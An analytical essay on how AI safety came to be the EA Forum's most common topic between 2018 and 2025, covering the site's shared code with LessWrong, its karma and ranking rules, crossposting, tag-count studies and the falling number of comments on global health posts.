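# The EA Forum's shift toward AI safety and governance, 2018 to 2025

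## What is the EA Forum, and how does writing about AI reach it?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money, and then do it. They divide the world's problems into cause areas. Some work on global health and development, which covers disease and poverty in poor countries, and some on animal welfare. Others work on threats to humanity as a whole, chiefly pandemics and advanced AI. Many in this last group are longtermists, who believe that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, and AI governance is work on the laws, policies and institutions that steer its development.

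The EA Forum is the effective altruism movement's main public discussion site. Anyone can open an account and publish there, and posts include long research reports, job adverts, complaints about EA organisations and half-formed ideas. The site is small by social media standards. *"Community" posts have their own section, subforums are closing, and more*, by three of the Forum's managers (Lizka, Phadke and Clifford, 2023), estimates that it had a little under 10,000 monthly users, of whom perhaps 1,000 to 3,000 wrote anything. Between 2018 and 2025 AI safety went from one subject among several to the site's most common topic.

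The Forum opened in 2014 with posts from a group blog that ran from 2012 to 2014, according to *Effective Altruism Forum*, the site's wiki entry on itself. Ryan Carey, who had set up the Forum, later asked the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, to take it over. CEA has run the site since 2017 and pays the Forum team, the staff who look after its software, moderation and events.

In 2018 CEA had to replace the Forum's software because the company that hosted the site was about to stop supporting it. *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* (Duda et al., 2018) described four options: adapt an off-the-shelf product, patch the old code, write something new, or borrow the code of LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI. CEA chose LessWrong's code. LessWrong's developers had just spent a year building a site for what the CEA staff called "a community adjacent to ours", and they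 worked close to CEA's programmers in Berkeley. Carey pointed out in the comments on the announcement that the first Forum had also grown out of LessWrong's code.

The new site launched in November 2018. Its lead developer, commenting on LessWrong's notice, *The new Effective Altruism forum just launched*, described it as a copy of the LessWrong code "with fairly minimal changes". One early user complained that the two sites were almost impossible to tell apart once the logo had scrolled off the screen. They continued to share code for years, with separate settings and programmers. In June 2026, Etherington (2026) announced in *EA Forum Update* that the Forum had begun moving to its own codebase.

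The sites shared software but were managed separately. CEA said in 2018 that it had views on which causes deserved priority but that the Forum "should reflect the community", and it promised to moderate for good discussion, not particular conclusions. Carey wanted slightly more steering, and thought administrators could fairly shape the content a little by writing, promoting and voting on posts. CEA replied that its staff would write and vote.

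### How a post becomes visible

A moderator checks a newcomer's first post for spam before it appears. After that, anything the user publishes goes to the Frontpage, the Forum's main list of posts, unless the user opts out or the post is about the EA community.

The new Forum accepted very technical AI writing on its Frontpage from the start, though its guide didn't initially make this clear. *What's Changing With the New Forum?* (Gertler, 2018) at first described Frontpage posts as useful even to readers who knew only the basic concepts of EA. A user called Richard asked how this applied to a post on AI safety for people who already knew some machine learning. The Forum team answered that it wanted such posts on the Frontpage, and Gertler rewrote the definition.

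Each post then gets one or more topic tags, such as "AI safety" or "Farmed animal welfare", which the author, a reader or a moderator can add. The Forum's rule of thumb is that a tag should not surprise someone who has skimmed the post. Readers can also vote on a tag's relevance, and enough votes against it will remove it.

Readers also vote on the post, and the net result is its karma. Votes count for more from users whose own writing has earned more karma. Under the 2018 scheme, an ordinary vote was worth one point from a new user, two from a user with 1,000 karma and three from a user with 25,000. Holding down the vote button casts a strong vote, which was worth one point from a new user, six from a user with 1,000 karma and 16 from a user with 500,000, the top of the scale. At the time, nobody on the Forum had a strong vote worth more than eight points.

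CEA defended the weighting as a way to keep standards high, and noted that the users with the most karma held very different views. Several commenters disliked it. One had mostly stopped posting on the old Forum because, in their experience, votes went to entertaining posts and to opinions that readers already shared. Another warned that people with unpopular opinions would see how others voted and leave without saying why. Neither was thinking of AI, but the same concern applies to it. If the users with heavy votes care more about AI than other readers do, AI posts will rank higher than they would if all votes counted equally. The rules permit this, but one cannot tell from them whether it happened.

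A post's place on the Frontpage depends on its karma and age. CEA said in 2018 that it would use a slightly modified version of the ranking on Hacker News, a news site for programmers, but didn't specify the modifications. According to *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), Hacker News raises a story's votes minus one to the power 0.8, then divides the result by a power of the sum of its age in hours and two. Penalties then lower some stories. A new post therefore starts high and sinks as it ages, and more karma makes it sink later.

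Logged-in readers can change the karma figure used in this sum. Following a topic adds 25 points to every post with that tag. The "reduce" setting halves the figure, and "hide" removes the posts altogether. Readers can also enter their own number.

Suppose a post about AI has 80 karma and a post about hens, published in the same hour, has 60. A reader with no filters sees the AI post first. For a reader who follows "AI safety", the AI post counts as having 105 karma, so its lead grows. For a reader who has reduced the topic, it counts as having 40, so the post about hens appears first. If the Forum kept Hacker News's exponent, the ranking score changes proportionally a little less than karma does, so cutting 80 karma to 40 would lower the score by about 43 percent.

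Following a topic adds a fixed 25 points to a post's score, which mainly helps posts that other readers ignored. It more than triples the score of a post with 10 karma but adds an eighth to one with 200. The other setting halves a post's score, whatever its karma.

Readers tired of AI could have filtered out some of it at any time since the filters arrived, but hardly anyone uses them. *Design changes & the community section* (Lizka, Stenlund and colleagues, 2023) gave the fact that "very few people" use such options as a reason not to build more. Most visitors therefore see the default ranking. After the Forum changed its software in 2026, one user found that the settings for reducing topics had disappeared on mobile and could not restore them.

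A few parts of the site bypass the ranking. Since September 2022, managers have been able to "curate" a post, which returns it to the top of the Frontpage with a star beside it. The site also has a library of recommended reading. In February 2023, a user complained that the series listed first were overwhelmingly about AI safety and wanted a mix that included global poverty, animal welfare and pandemics.

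### The special treatment of "Community" posts

The Forum has never given posts about the EA movement itself the same prominence as other posts. From 2018 it kept them in a separate "Community" category, so that newcomers would see EA's ideas before the arguments about organisations and norms. Later these posts appeared on the Frontpage with a ranking penalty of 25 karma.

In June 2022 the Forum team changed the handicap on "Community" posts from a fixed deduction to a percentage, because karma totals had risen and the fixed deduction had little effect. For people with existing accounts who had never adjusted the setting, these posts counted at 25 percent below their real karma. For logged-out visitors and new accounts, the cut was 50 percent. A post with 300 karma, which had counted as 275 under the old rule, now counted as 225 for the first group and 150 for the second.

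The team reasoned that everyone in EA has an opinion about EA, so a post on the movement's culture can draw votes from the whole readership, while a good post on vaccine supply draws them from the few people who follow the subject. Lizka and Ben, two members of CEA's online team, developed this point in January 2023 and suggested a separate tab for opinion about the community. The matter was pressing by then because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of EA's largest donors, had collapsed in November 2022, and the Forum was full of argument about it.

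On 10 February 2023 the team moved "Community" posts off the main list and into a section lower on the page that showed three at a time. Only moderators and their helpers could now apply the tag, because the team feared authors would try to avoid it. In March, after 45 survey responses and at least 20 interviews, the team kept the section and collapsed it by default. Engagement with "Community" posts had fallen 8 percent in the first month, but engagement with the whole Forum had fallen 7 percent, so the section might have had almost no effect. One user pointed out that a before-and-after comparison could not show cause. By May the drop was large, and Howard (2023), in *Forum update*, attributed it to either the new section or a natural lull.

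Posts about AI risk mostly count as posts about the world, so they stay on the main list. Moving the movement's disputes off that list left more room for AI, and equally for other causes such as malaria and hen welfare. The team's figures are not broken down by cause, so we cannot tell from them which gained most.

The community tag is also applied to some AI posts and not others. In *The 'community' tag is problematic*, Arepo (2025) listed 18 recent titles and invited readers to guess which ten did not have the tag. One of the ten was a post on why its author was excited about training AI safety talent, while a working document on whether the AI company Anthropic had sped up AI development or weakened policy efforts was tagged. A commenter added that an opinion piece arguing that AI safety was training too many researchers had the tag, but a grantmaker's case for more recruitment did not.

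Arepo suspected a bias towards CEA and its friends. Lizka, who had left the Forum team by then, agreed that the line had always been fuzzy and said this still bothered her. But she denied that the section was created to bury the FTX scandal, since the first attempts at it predated the scandal. A former moderator gave a more ordinary explanation, that someone with no interest in EA as a social group might still want to read about AI safety careers. This explains the treatment of the talent post, but does less to explain why criticism of an AI company should count as community business. The 18 titles were also picked to make a point, so they cannot show how often such cases occur.

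### The routes from the neighbouring sites

Much of the public writing on AI risk begins on two sites related to the EA Forum, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong's developers opened the Alignment Forum in 2018 for technical research on AI alignment, roughly the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. It began with 50 to 100 members from places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and university institutes. Before the launch, 34 of the invited researchers estimated how much they would write, and their estimates totaled about one post a day. The site's software automatically copies every post and comment to LessWrong, and members can promote good LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum.

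That automatic copying did not extend to the EA Forum. When CEA announced its plans in July 2018, the first request in the comments was for the same sort of link between LessWrong and the EA Forum. The Forum's developers answered that it was "unfortunately not going to be possible in the same way". The Alignment Forum and LessWrong ran on one server and one database, and an Alignment Forum post was a LessWrong post with an extra label. The EA Forum had its own database. CEA also wanted to keep the Forum a separate project so that it could have a different karma system or homepage later.

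Someone asked again in November and was told that link posts were the only option, though a one-click button might be added one day. So a technical alignment paper on the Alignment Forum could appear on LessWrong with no extra work from its author, but someone had to post a link for it to appear on the EA Forum.

People brought writing from elsewhere to the Forum in several ways. Any user could publish a link post, which links to a text on another site and lets people discuss it on the Forum. Authors could also crosspost their full text, and under the Forum's guidance, anyone else was supposed to get the author's permission first. CEA invited LessWrong's readers to crosspost anything relevant to both communities, with each site moderating its own copy.

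By December 2018 the Forum team had also asked "lots of organizations and writers" whether it could repost their work. It would fix the formatting and post the work under the writer's own account. If bloggers who wrote on EA subjects asked, the team would set up their blogs to post to the Forum automatically. None of these offers was specific to AI.

In 2022, the EA Forum and LessWrong added a crossposting option. By September, an author drafting a post on either site could tick a box to publish it on both. Later edits to the original carried over to the copy. Comments stayed separate, but each page had a notice pointing to the discussion on the other site. Before this, one user recalled, crossposting meant publishing twice and then editing at least one version to add the links.

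At first anyone could use the button. A LessWrong moderator wrote in *Forum + LW relationship*, a discussion thread on the EA Forum, that a number of early crossposts had scored badly and "seemed to be making the site worse". LessWrong therefore began to require 100 LessWrong karma from anyone crossposting there from the EA Forum. The moderator thought that having a little karma shows some familiarity with the receiving site's culture and makes it less likely that the author just wants the largest possible audience.

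The moderator believed that posts going from LessWrong to the EA Forum likewise required 100 EA Forum karma. Another commenter said the rule required 100 karma on both sites, in either direction. Either way, a LessWrong writer with no record on the EA Forum could not use the button to post there. The rule was a response to EA writing that LessWrong's readers did not want, and nobody in the thread described a similar problem with AI posts going to the EA Forum.

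Users who did not meet the threshold could still crosspost manually, but the interface did not make the threshold clear. One user who had never managed to crosspost learned the probable reason from the thread. In August 2026 the crosspost button failed for at least one author, apparently because the Forum's new software was intercepting the login request.

### Did the ties to LessWrong help or harm?

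The moderator gave this explanation in a thread that began, some time after the FTX collapse, with a broader question about how heavy linking with LessWrong had affected the Forum's content and EA. The person asking wondered about writing style and about a "perhaps disproportionate rationalist representation" (rationalists are the people who gather around LessWrong).

The most detailed complaint came from a user who found LessWrong overconfident, fond of jargon and inclined to rate its own members' insights above those of established experts. The site's discussions seemed plainly wrong to this user on subjects they knew well, including medicine and global health. But the user had no settled view of its writing on AI, and said they did not know how much EA owed to LessWrong historically. Another commenter called LessWrong "cringe", citing its indifference to how things look or feel to outsiders,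 long research pieces that nobody can check, too many expected-value calculations, and a voting system that gives more power to those who already have it.

LessWrong's defenders answered these criticisms point by point. One wrote that open argument is healthy for a movement, and that the FTX affair was evidence for this. The same defender said that the long reports mostly came from Open Philanthropy, EA's largest funder, and that the expected-value calculations came from EA's early work on comparing charities. The defender could not recall seeing such a calculation on LessWrong. Another user thought EA was at its best when it applied LessWrong's standards of reasoning to altruistic goals, and worried that the two were drifting apart. Another reader wanted distance between them to protect LessWrong in case EA did something reckless.

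Some of the disagreement was about software. A user worried that decisions good for LessWrong would end up on the EA Forum by default, but had no example to offer. Someone replied that this had been a fair description of the early years, but that the Forum's own programming team had since grown larger than LessWrong's. A commenter had raised a similar worry in July 2018, objecting to copying LessWrong's karma system because any subtle harm it did to discussion would then occur on both sites. The developers agreed, but said they wanted to keep changes to a minimum until the move was finished.

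Hardly anyone in the later thread argued about AI itself. One commenter came closest, in a long comment accusing LessWrong of masking its influence within EA and of steering "numerous programs to one cause", without naming the cause. That claim is about people and institutions, and it could be true even if nobody had ever crossposted anything.

In the thread, a user who writes for both sites asked how much the button had increased the number of crossposts and which kinds of post had become more common as a result. The user suggested that the Forum team could find out. Nobody replied with a count, and the only remark on volume was one user's impression that there were "not a ton" of crossposts.

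Without a count of crossposts by topic, we cannot say what share of the Forum's AI posts came from LessWrong, or whether AI posts were crossposted more often than others. The crossposting button arrived in 2022, shortly before LessWrong's output on AI surged, so a rise in AI crossposts after that year could come from the button or from there being more AI posts to share. Some writers would have copied their posts over by hand anyway.

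## How much of the Forum was about AI, and when did that change?

The Forum lets outsiders download its posts, so anyone can count their tags. Three such counts, published between 2022 and 2024, cover AI. AI's share of posts began to rise around autumn 2021, and "AI safety" became the most common tag in March 2023. It is harder to say how high the share rose, because all three counts show it only in charts. Nobody has counted crossposts by topic.

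### The three counts

A user called MathiasKB made the first count in April 2022, after a discussion about whether EA had given up on global development. MathiasKB downloaded every post, sorted them by tag into the broad categories on the Forum's topics page, and plotted the number in each category each year. Over the site's whole history, the AI category had roughly as many posts as animal welfare or other catastrophic risks, and there were many more posts on subjects such as community building and rationality. The mix had hardly changed from year to year. MathiasKB thought noise could explain most of the movement, but added that interest in AI "looks to be going up".

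One commenter asked about category borders, since nuclear war was listed under catastrophic risks but could as easily have gone under long-term risks. MathiasKB agreed that longtermist subjects might look smaller than they were because the topics page split them up. This affects AI less because it had its own category. The bigger limitation for AI is that yearly totals are slow to show a change. If AI posts began to rise sharply in autumn 2021, most of the posts in the 2021 total came before the rise, and the 2022 total covered little more than three months.

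In July 2023 a user called JWS made a monthly version, which shows the change much better. JWS doubted the common claim that EA had abandoned bed nets for exotic risks, and checked it against the Forum's tags from September 2014 to June 2023. Of about 950 tags, JWS kept the 50 most used, and 92 percent of posts had at least one of them. For the ten most common, JWS plotted the percentage of each month's posts that had the tag, averaged over six months.

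For most of those years, no topic was much more common than the others. The share for "AI safety" began to rise around autumn 2021, and by mid-2023 it was the highest any topic had reached on the Forum. Of the 50 tags, "AI safety" was the last to reach half of its total, so AI posts were concentrated later in the period than posts under any other tag.

The Forum was growing for most of this time. Monthly posts peaked in August 2022, and comments and votes peaked in November 2022, when FTX collapsed. A raw count of AI posts would have risen with the site even if nobody's interests had changed, so it helps that JWS used percentages. There was also no unusual rush of newcomers, as first-time posters made up about a third of each month's posters throughout the last few years of the data. The newcomers of 2022 may still have cared more about AI than those of 2019, but the count doesn't break down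 their posts by topic.

In *EA EDA*, JWS (2024) analysed the data again in May 2024, looking only at 2023, including comments as well as posts, and averaging over 21 days instead of six months. At the start of February 2023, the leading tags were "Building effective altruism" and "Community". Both declined through the year. "AI safety" passed them in March and stayed ahead until December.

In 2023, the "AI safety" tag had the most posts, but it ranked third for both comments and total karma, behind the same two tags about the EA movement. MathiasKB had found a similar pattern for the years up to 2022, when posts on particular causes tended to get the fewest votes and comments, and posts criticizing EA tended to get the most. "Large Language Models" was among the ten tags with the lowest average karma in 2023, counting only tags with at least 20 posts.

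*EA EDA* gives percentages for some causes in its text but not for AI. However, global health posts made up 14.7 percent of the total at the end of 2023 and AI safety was still ahead, so AI safety's share must have been higher.

"AI safety" also led partly because other topics declined. The Forum team had moved "Community" posts off the main list in February, and posts of all kinds became fewer over the year. That decline could have put "AI safety" first in March without anyone writing more about AI, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation because the topic had been climbing since 2021.

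### 2024 and 2025

Brooks and two colleagues later collected the Forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025 during a Future of Life Foundation fellowship on using AI to help people reason. They used the data mainly to try out tools rather than to count topics. Brooks had software sort the posts by similarity into 2, 5, 12, 30 and 60 groups. The size of the AI groups would have shown what share of posts were about AI without relying on anyone's tags, but the write-up doesn't report it.

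Brooks also built a tool that tracks how often a word appears. It showed few notable trends apart from soil, nematodes and mites, the subjects of a debate about the welfare of tiny animals. In July 2025 "nematode" was a more popular keyword than "existential risk". A post about AI policy or AI timelines need not contain the words "existential risk", so this comparison doesn't show that nematodes had overtaken AI.

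The most useful evidence is a set of monthly summaries for January to August 2025, apparently written by a language model. Each month has a one-sentence summary and a longer one. Six of the eight one-sentence summaries mention AI. The exceptions are May, on funding shortages and "the soul of EA", and August, on real-world successes, burnout and frogs. All eight longer summaries discuss AI, and those for January, April and August describe it as dominating the conversation. The longer summary for June leads with a dispute about whether morality is objective.

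These summaries are weak evidence of how much of the Forum was about AI. They focus on what was striking, in excitable language, and they also cover animal welfare every month. A subject could appear in all eight summaries whether it made up 10 percent of the posts or 50 percent.

Nobody appears to have published AI's share of posts for 2024 or 2025. At the end of 2024, the EA Forum's *Data on the EA community* page, which collects surveys and statistics, listed no topic count more recent than JWS's. CEA's public dashboard tracks usage, such as hours of engagement and monthly active users, rather than post topics. A newcomer's post, *Is EA half AI*, counted at least six AI threads among 11 in a single screenshot of the front page.

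Bergman (2022) cleaned another user's download of Forum data and shared it for free in *(Cleaned) EA Forum data for your interest and enjoyment*, along with an interactive chart of popular tags. AI probably stayed in first place through 2025, but this is an inference from its rank at the end of 2023 and how often it comes up in the summaries.

### Technical work and governance

The tag counts don't show how much of the AI writing was about algorithms and how much was about laws, because the EA Forum's *AI safety* tag covers both. Governance also has a narrower tag, *AI governance*, and a post on regulation can have either tag or both.

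"AI governance" was not among the ten most used tags of 2023, so it appeared on fewer posts than "Animal welfare", which came tenth. "Policy" came seventh, but it covers all kinds of policy. Subtracting posts tagged "AI governance" from the "AI safety" total would not give a reliable count of technical posts, because the "AI safety" tag was also used for posts about governance. In April 2024, the EA Forum's log of recent uses of that tag included "AI Regulation is Unsafe" and "Should we break up Google DeepMind?".

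At least three of the ten posts shown in the log had titles with no evident connection to AI: one on clean water, one on the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and one on failing to get jobs at EA organisations. Titles can mislead, ten posts is a tiny sample, and readers can vote to remove a wrong tag. Still, the AI safety counts include some posts about other subjects.

### How tags can exaggerate a rise

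A more general problem is that people now put more tags on each post, which alone can raise a topic's share of posts. JWS found an average of 1.6 tags per post in September 2014 and 3.9 in June 2023.

Suppose that in a month with 100 posts, 10 are mainly about AI and another 20 touch on it, such as a careers guide with a few paragraphs on AI jobs. Suppose also that taggers give each post one tag for its main subject, then spread any further tags evenly over five lesser subjects.

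Using more tags per post can raise the share of posts tagged AI even if the posts don't change. Suppose each of 100 posts has one main subject, which always gets a tag, and five lesser subjects, which are equally likely to get any remaining tags. AI is the main subject of ten posts and a lesser subject of 20 others. At an average of 1.6 tags per post, each lesser subject has a 12 percent chance of being tagged, so about 2.4 of the 20 get the AI tag and AI's share is 12.4 percent. At 3.9 tags per post, the chance is 58 percent, so about 11.6 of the 20 get the tag and AI's share is 21.6 percent, an increase of nearly three-quarters.

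Dividing by the number of tags instead of the number of posts doesn't fix this. In the example, AI would appear to shrink from 7.8 percent of tags (12.4 of 160) to 5.5 percent (21.6 of 390).

We can't simply subtract the effect of extra tags from the rise in "AI safety", because JWS gave averages only for the first and last months. Extra tags should lift most topics together, but "AI safety" rose faster than the rest. Tagging could explain that difference only if posts on other subjects touched on AI unusually often. By 2023 they may well have, so I expect some inflation on top of a real increase.

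Early posts have the opposite problem, because many of them have no tags in JWS's data. The EA Forum introduced tags on 1 June 2020, so older posts were tagged retroactively or not at all. Some of the untagged posts are presumably about AI, which would make AI's starting share look too low and its growth too steep. This hardly affects the turn in autumn 2021, because tags had been in use for more than a year by then.

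In JWS's 2023 data, "AI risk" and "AI safety" were separate tags. "AI risk" peaked in mid-2022 and was then replaced by "AI safety", though JWS didn't know why. If authors were switching labels, part of the later growth in "AI safety" was only a change of name. Switching can't explain the growth before mid-2022, when both tags were rising.

By April 2024 the web address of the old "AI risk" topic led to "AI safety". JWS downloaded the data for the second study in May, so that study probably counted some posts as "AI safety" that the first had counted as "AI risk". Joining the two charts into one line would therefore be unwise. MathiasKB's single category for AI should avoid the problem.

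Finally, a lot of AI work never reaches the Forum. A commenter on MathiasKB's count argued that the Forum is a poor guide to how much effective altruists care about AI safety, because discussion of it largely happens elsewhere. AI's share could also rise just because authors copied more of their LessWrong posts to the Forum.

### ChatGPT came too late to start it

JWS suggested in 2023 that the rise had a lot to do with events outside EA, citing the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's appearance before the US Congress. The dates of these events match only part of the rise.

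| Date | Outside events | On the Forum and LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | | "AI safety" begins its rise on the Forum |
| April 2022 | Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 | AI posts surge on LessWrong |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT, on the 30th | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, on the 14th, and the pause letter | "AI safety" becomes the Forum's most common tag |

The rise began about a year before ChatGPT came out, and smoothing can't explain a gap that large. If JWS averaged each month with the three on either side, a jump could appear at most three months early. If JWS averaged the previous six months, it would appear late. JWS asked readers whether some AI-related event had happened in autumn 2021, but didn't suggest one.

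GPT-4 and the letter better explain why AI took the lead in March 2023, and *EA EDA* calls them the likely reason. The letter is the weaker explanation because a user posted it on the EA Forum on 29 March, so it could have helped AI into first place only if that happened in the last days of the month. It could more easily have helped AI stay there. By 18 April, someone had published a post called "Why is almost every post on the front page about AI safety?"

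Even for GPT-4, the only evidence of an effect is that its release and the rise in AI's share of posts came in the same month, soon after the Forum team had moved AI's main rival topic down the page. JWS also raised the possibility of an information cascade, in which people write about AI because they see others doing so. A chart of monthly shares would look much the same under either explanation. Telling them apart would require reading the posts to see what prompted them, and none of the three counts involved that.

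The surge in AI posts was more sudden on LessWrong. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), by a member of the site's team, reports that none of LessWrong's six main tags, including AI, had more than 30 percent of posts during 2021. From April 2022 the number of AI posts rose sharply, until the front page was often almost entirely about AI. The number of posts on most other subjects stayed about level, so the AI posts added to that writing rather than replacing it.

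The post gives several causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, published two very bleak essays on humanity's chances of surviving AI, the first in April. PaLM and DALL-E 2 appeared around the same time. Programmes that recruited people into alignment research were also starting to produce full-time researchers, who wrote about their work.

LessWrong's surge can't have started the Forum's rise, which began about half a year earlier. MathiasKB's count supports this order, because it already showed AI rising in data that ended in the second week of April 2022. The surge may have sped up the Forum's rise, especially once the crossposting button made copying easy. Or the two sites may have responded separately to the same news and hiring. More paid researchers would mean more AI posts on both sites, but no count separates their posts from everyone else's.

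## Did global health, animal welfare and other causes lose ground?

The whole Forum grew for years before AI safety became its most common tag, so other causes did not have to shrink for that to happen. The claim that AI "crowded out" global health or animal welfare could mean that those causes got fewer posts, a smaller share of the site's posts, or less attention per post. There is little evidence of the first two up to the end of 2023. There is better evidence of the third, but only for global health.

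### Numbers and shares of posts

JWS found that global health's share of posts rose slowly between September 2014 and June 2023. The number of global health posts rose faster than the share because the whole site was growing. The median post tagged "Longtermism" was published earlier than the median post tagged "Global health & development", the opposite of what we would expect if the forum had moved from global health to longtermism.

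Part of the slow rise could come from the growing number of tags on each post. MathiasKB found that global development had a smaller share of posts in 2022 than in the site's first years, but that the share had hardly changed since 2016. The two counts differ for the early period, when many posts had no tags, but neither shows a lasting fall after 2016. Global development was never a large subject, with about half as many posts as AI or animal welfare over the site's history to 2022. MathiasKB thought this might be because organisations published their reports on their own websites.

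Animal welfare lost some share. MathiasKB put its peak in 2018 and 2019, and JWS put it around 2020, with a slight decline afterwards. AI posts began to rise in autumn 2021, so they can't have started that decline. One commenter had heard other animal advocates worry that EA was losing interest in animals. The commenter found MathiasKB's charts reassuring because the drop looked like a return to normal after an unusual peak.

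Both causes then gained share in 2023, the year AI took first place. From the start to the end of JWS's series for that year, animal welfare rose from 7.9 to 13.9 percent of posts and global health from 9.9 to 14.7 percent. JWS couldn't tell whether they were recovering after AI and the movement's own disputes had reduced their share early in the year, or whether December's appeals for donations had raised it for a few weeks. The total number of posts was falling, but it would have had to fall by a third before the number of global health posts fell, and by 43 percent before the number of animal welfare posts did.

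JWS tentatively concluded that the Forum had added AI to its other subjects rather than replacing them. The tagging system allows for this, since a post on how AI might change vaccine delivery can count towards both AI and global health. JWS acknowledged that some people and organisations might have switched causes, and that the centre of the movement might have shifted further than the rest.

The evidence for 2024 and 2025 is only suggestive. Brooks, who noticed the surge in words such as "nematode", believed that people concerned with animal suffering were becoming more vocal as EA moved towards AI safety. Forum users also published a burst of urgent posts about global health in January 2025, when the new US administration threatened PEPFAR, the American programme against AIDS.

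### Fewer comments on global health

The strongest complaint about lost attention came from Nick Laing, a regular commenter who works in northern Uganda. In *GHD discussion here is slowly dying*, Laing (2026) reported that global health still accounted for about one post in 20, and that the number of such posts had held steady. But the average post now received about two comments, down from over six in December 2022, when Laing joined. Forum managers had also curated only two global health posts in the previous year.

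One post in 20 is 5 percent, far below JWS's figures. A decline after 2023 can't explain the gap, because Laing describes the proportion as unchanged. The two accounts therefore overlap throughout 2023, and they differ by a factor of two to three. Different counting rules are a more likely cause. JWS counted every post with the global health tag, even if global health was a side issue. Laing downloaded the data with an AI coding tool and published graphs without stating which posts qualified. If Laing counted only posts mainly about global health, 5 percent could be compatible with 14.7 percent, but this is a guess. The difference between the two figures is not good evidence of a decline.

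December 2022 is also an awkward starting point because comments across the Forum had peaked in November, when FTX collapsed, and activity then shrank. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report* (2025), which covers CEA's programmes, describes Forum engagement as stabilising in the year to June 2025 after two years of decline. Some of the fall from six comments to two could therefore reflect the decline in activity across the Forum.

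In the comments on Laing's post, Toby Tremlett, who manages the Forum's content for CEA, wondered what the trends looked like for other causes. Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter, replied with a comparison that avoids the FTX peak. Grilo estimated from Laing's graph that global health posts had received about nine comments each in early 2021, so the fall to two was about 78 percent. Over the same period, the site's daily hours of engagement and its monthly number of posts with at least 2 karma had both risen slightly. Hours per post across the Forum had therefore stayed about level, and Grilo suspected that comments per post had too. If so, comments per post fell much more for global health than for the rest of the Forum.

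The argument is weak where it infers comments from hours of engagement, because those hours include reading, and a site can keep its readers while fewer of them write anything. Tremlett had said he might try to work out the trends for other causes himself. The most useful figure would be comments per AI post, which would show whether AI gained the discussion that global health lost or whether comments fell everywhere.

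Measured from Grilo's starting point, comments per post fell by about seven, and about three of those were lost before Laing arrived. Posts on most subjects were increasing in 2021 and 2022, so commenters had more to choose from. AI posts were part of that growth and may have drawn some commenters away, since they were already increasing before Laing arrived.

The 2023 rankings suggest that readers liked global health posts more than they discussed them. The global health tag came sixth for number of posts and sixth for total karma, but tenth for comments. Animal welfare was tenth for posts and eighth for karma, and didn't make the top ten for comments. The figure on curated posts is harder to interpret because managers choose what to curate. Laing took the figure as a sign of falling quality, but thought the managers had probably missed a few decent posts.

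### Why did the discussion shrink?

Laing offered seven guesses and wasn't sure of any of them. One was that EA's interest had shifted to AI and longtermism. Another was that people who care about global health felt less welcome when they saw "a sea of AI and animal welfare" on the front page. A reader called Chan later described something similar, having read global health posts for some time without daring to comment, partly out of self-consciousness and partly because the Forum seemed to have moved on to AI and animals. AI posts could discourage discussion of global health even if the topic kept all its readers, but one comment isn't enough to tell how common Chan's reaction was.

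Arepo, who had criticised the "Community" tag a year earlier, blamed EA's central organisations. Arepo wrote that the movement's global health fund was on indefinite hiatus, that the career advice group 80,000 Hours had turned almost entirely to other causes, and that the research group Rethink Priorities seemed to be moving towards animal welfare. Tom Vargas of Rethink Priorities replied that the group did not rank one cause above another and that much of its global health work was private. Arepo also badly underestimated how much EA's largest funder gives to global health.

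Arepo's point about new projects was stronger. The largest funders did not accept unsolicited applications for global health work, so someone with a new idea had little to gain from writing it up on the Forum. Laing named a group of donors that funded newer ventures, but Arepo found no sign that the group planned another funding round.

Another commenter, Nathan Young, asked whether the Forum had good discussion of AI either. Young thought that technical conversation had moved inside organisations because it wasn't much fun on the Forum, and that LessWrong did not have this problem. If Young is right, AI posts filled the front page without gaining the comments that global health lost.

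Laing also thought that more and better animal welfare posts might be drowning out global health. Some people comment on both subjects. When Brooks used software to find pairs of users who wrote similar comments, two of the five pairs picked out as most interesting often compared animal welfare with global health. These users may now be making that comparison under posts about shrimp welfare, but nobody has checked.

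Other explanations have less to do with the Forum's other content. Laing pointed to the newsletter platform Substack and to the private chat group of Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities. Michael Plant, who works on measuring wellbeing, mentioned a workshop the day before where academics and staff of EA organisations discussed how to compare gains in wellbeing with years of healthy life. Mo Putera thought that discussion that influences decisions had moved inside organisations as the field became more professional, and that these organisations had probably hired some of the best early commenters.

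People who write on Substack can still post links on the Forum, so the steady number of posts doesn't rule out a move to Substack. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), for example, is a lightly adapted Substack article. A link like this counts as a Forum post even if most of the replies appear elsewhere.

Hiring can explain only part of the fall in comments per global health post. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that the charity evaluator grew from 38 researchers to 79 in about two years. That would keep a lot of informed conversation inside GiveWell, but comments per post had been falling since early 2021.

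Arepo and Henry Howard both said they rarely commented because they had little to add on what works in global health. A commenter in *Is EA half AI* gave a similar explanation, calling AI "more fun to argue about on the internet" than poverty or animals. JWS said that few people have a considered view on the size of an effect in a nutrition trial, but anyone can produce an opinion about AI from first principles. Laing disagreed, and found some of the technical AI threads on LessWrong harder to follow than evidence on health programmes.

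The difficulty of the subject can't by itself explain a decline, because trials were no easier to interpret in 2021. Oscar D, who enjoys global health posts but works on AI governance, suggested that the easy intellectual gains had been made and that GiveWell's recent research was less surprising. Laing replied by listing unsettled questions, including whether to support economic growth or individually tested programmes, and how AI will affect the field. An organiser of an EA conference in Australasia had the same problem as the Forum. They struggled to find global health talks that were more than reports on another programme, while other causes seemed to have bigger open questions.

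I think the move into organisations and private channels is the best supported of these explanations, because several people described discussions they had taken part in or work that their own organisation kept private. AI may still have caused some of the decline, because when funders and career advisers turn to AI, newcomers who might have argued about malaria nets in public may never take up the subject.

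### What members say they want

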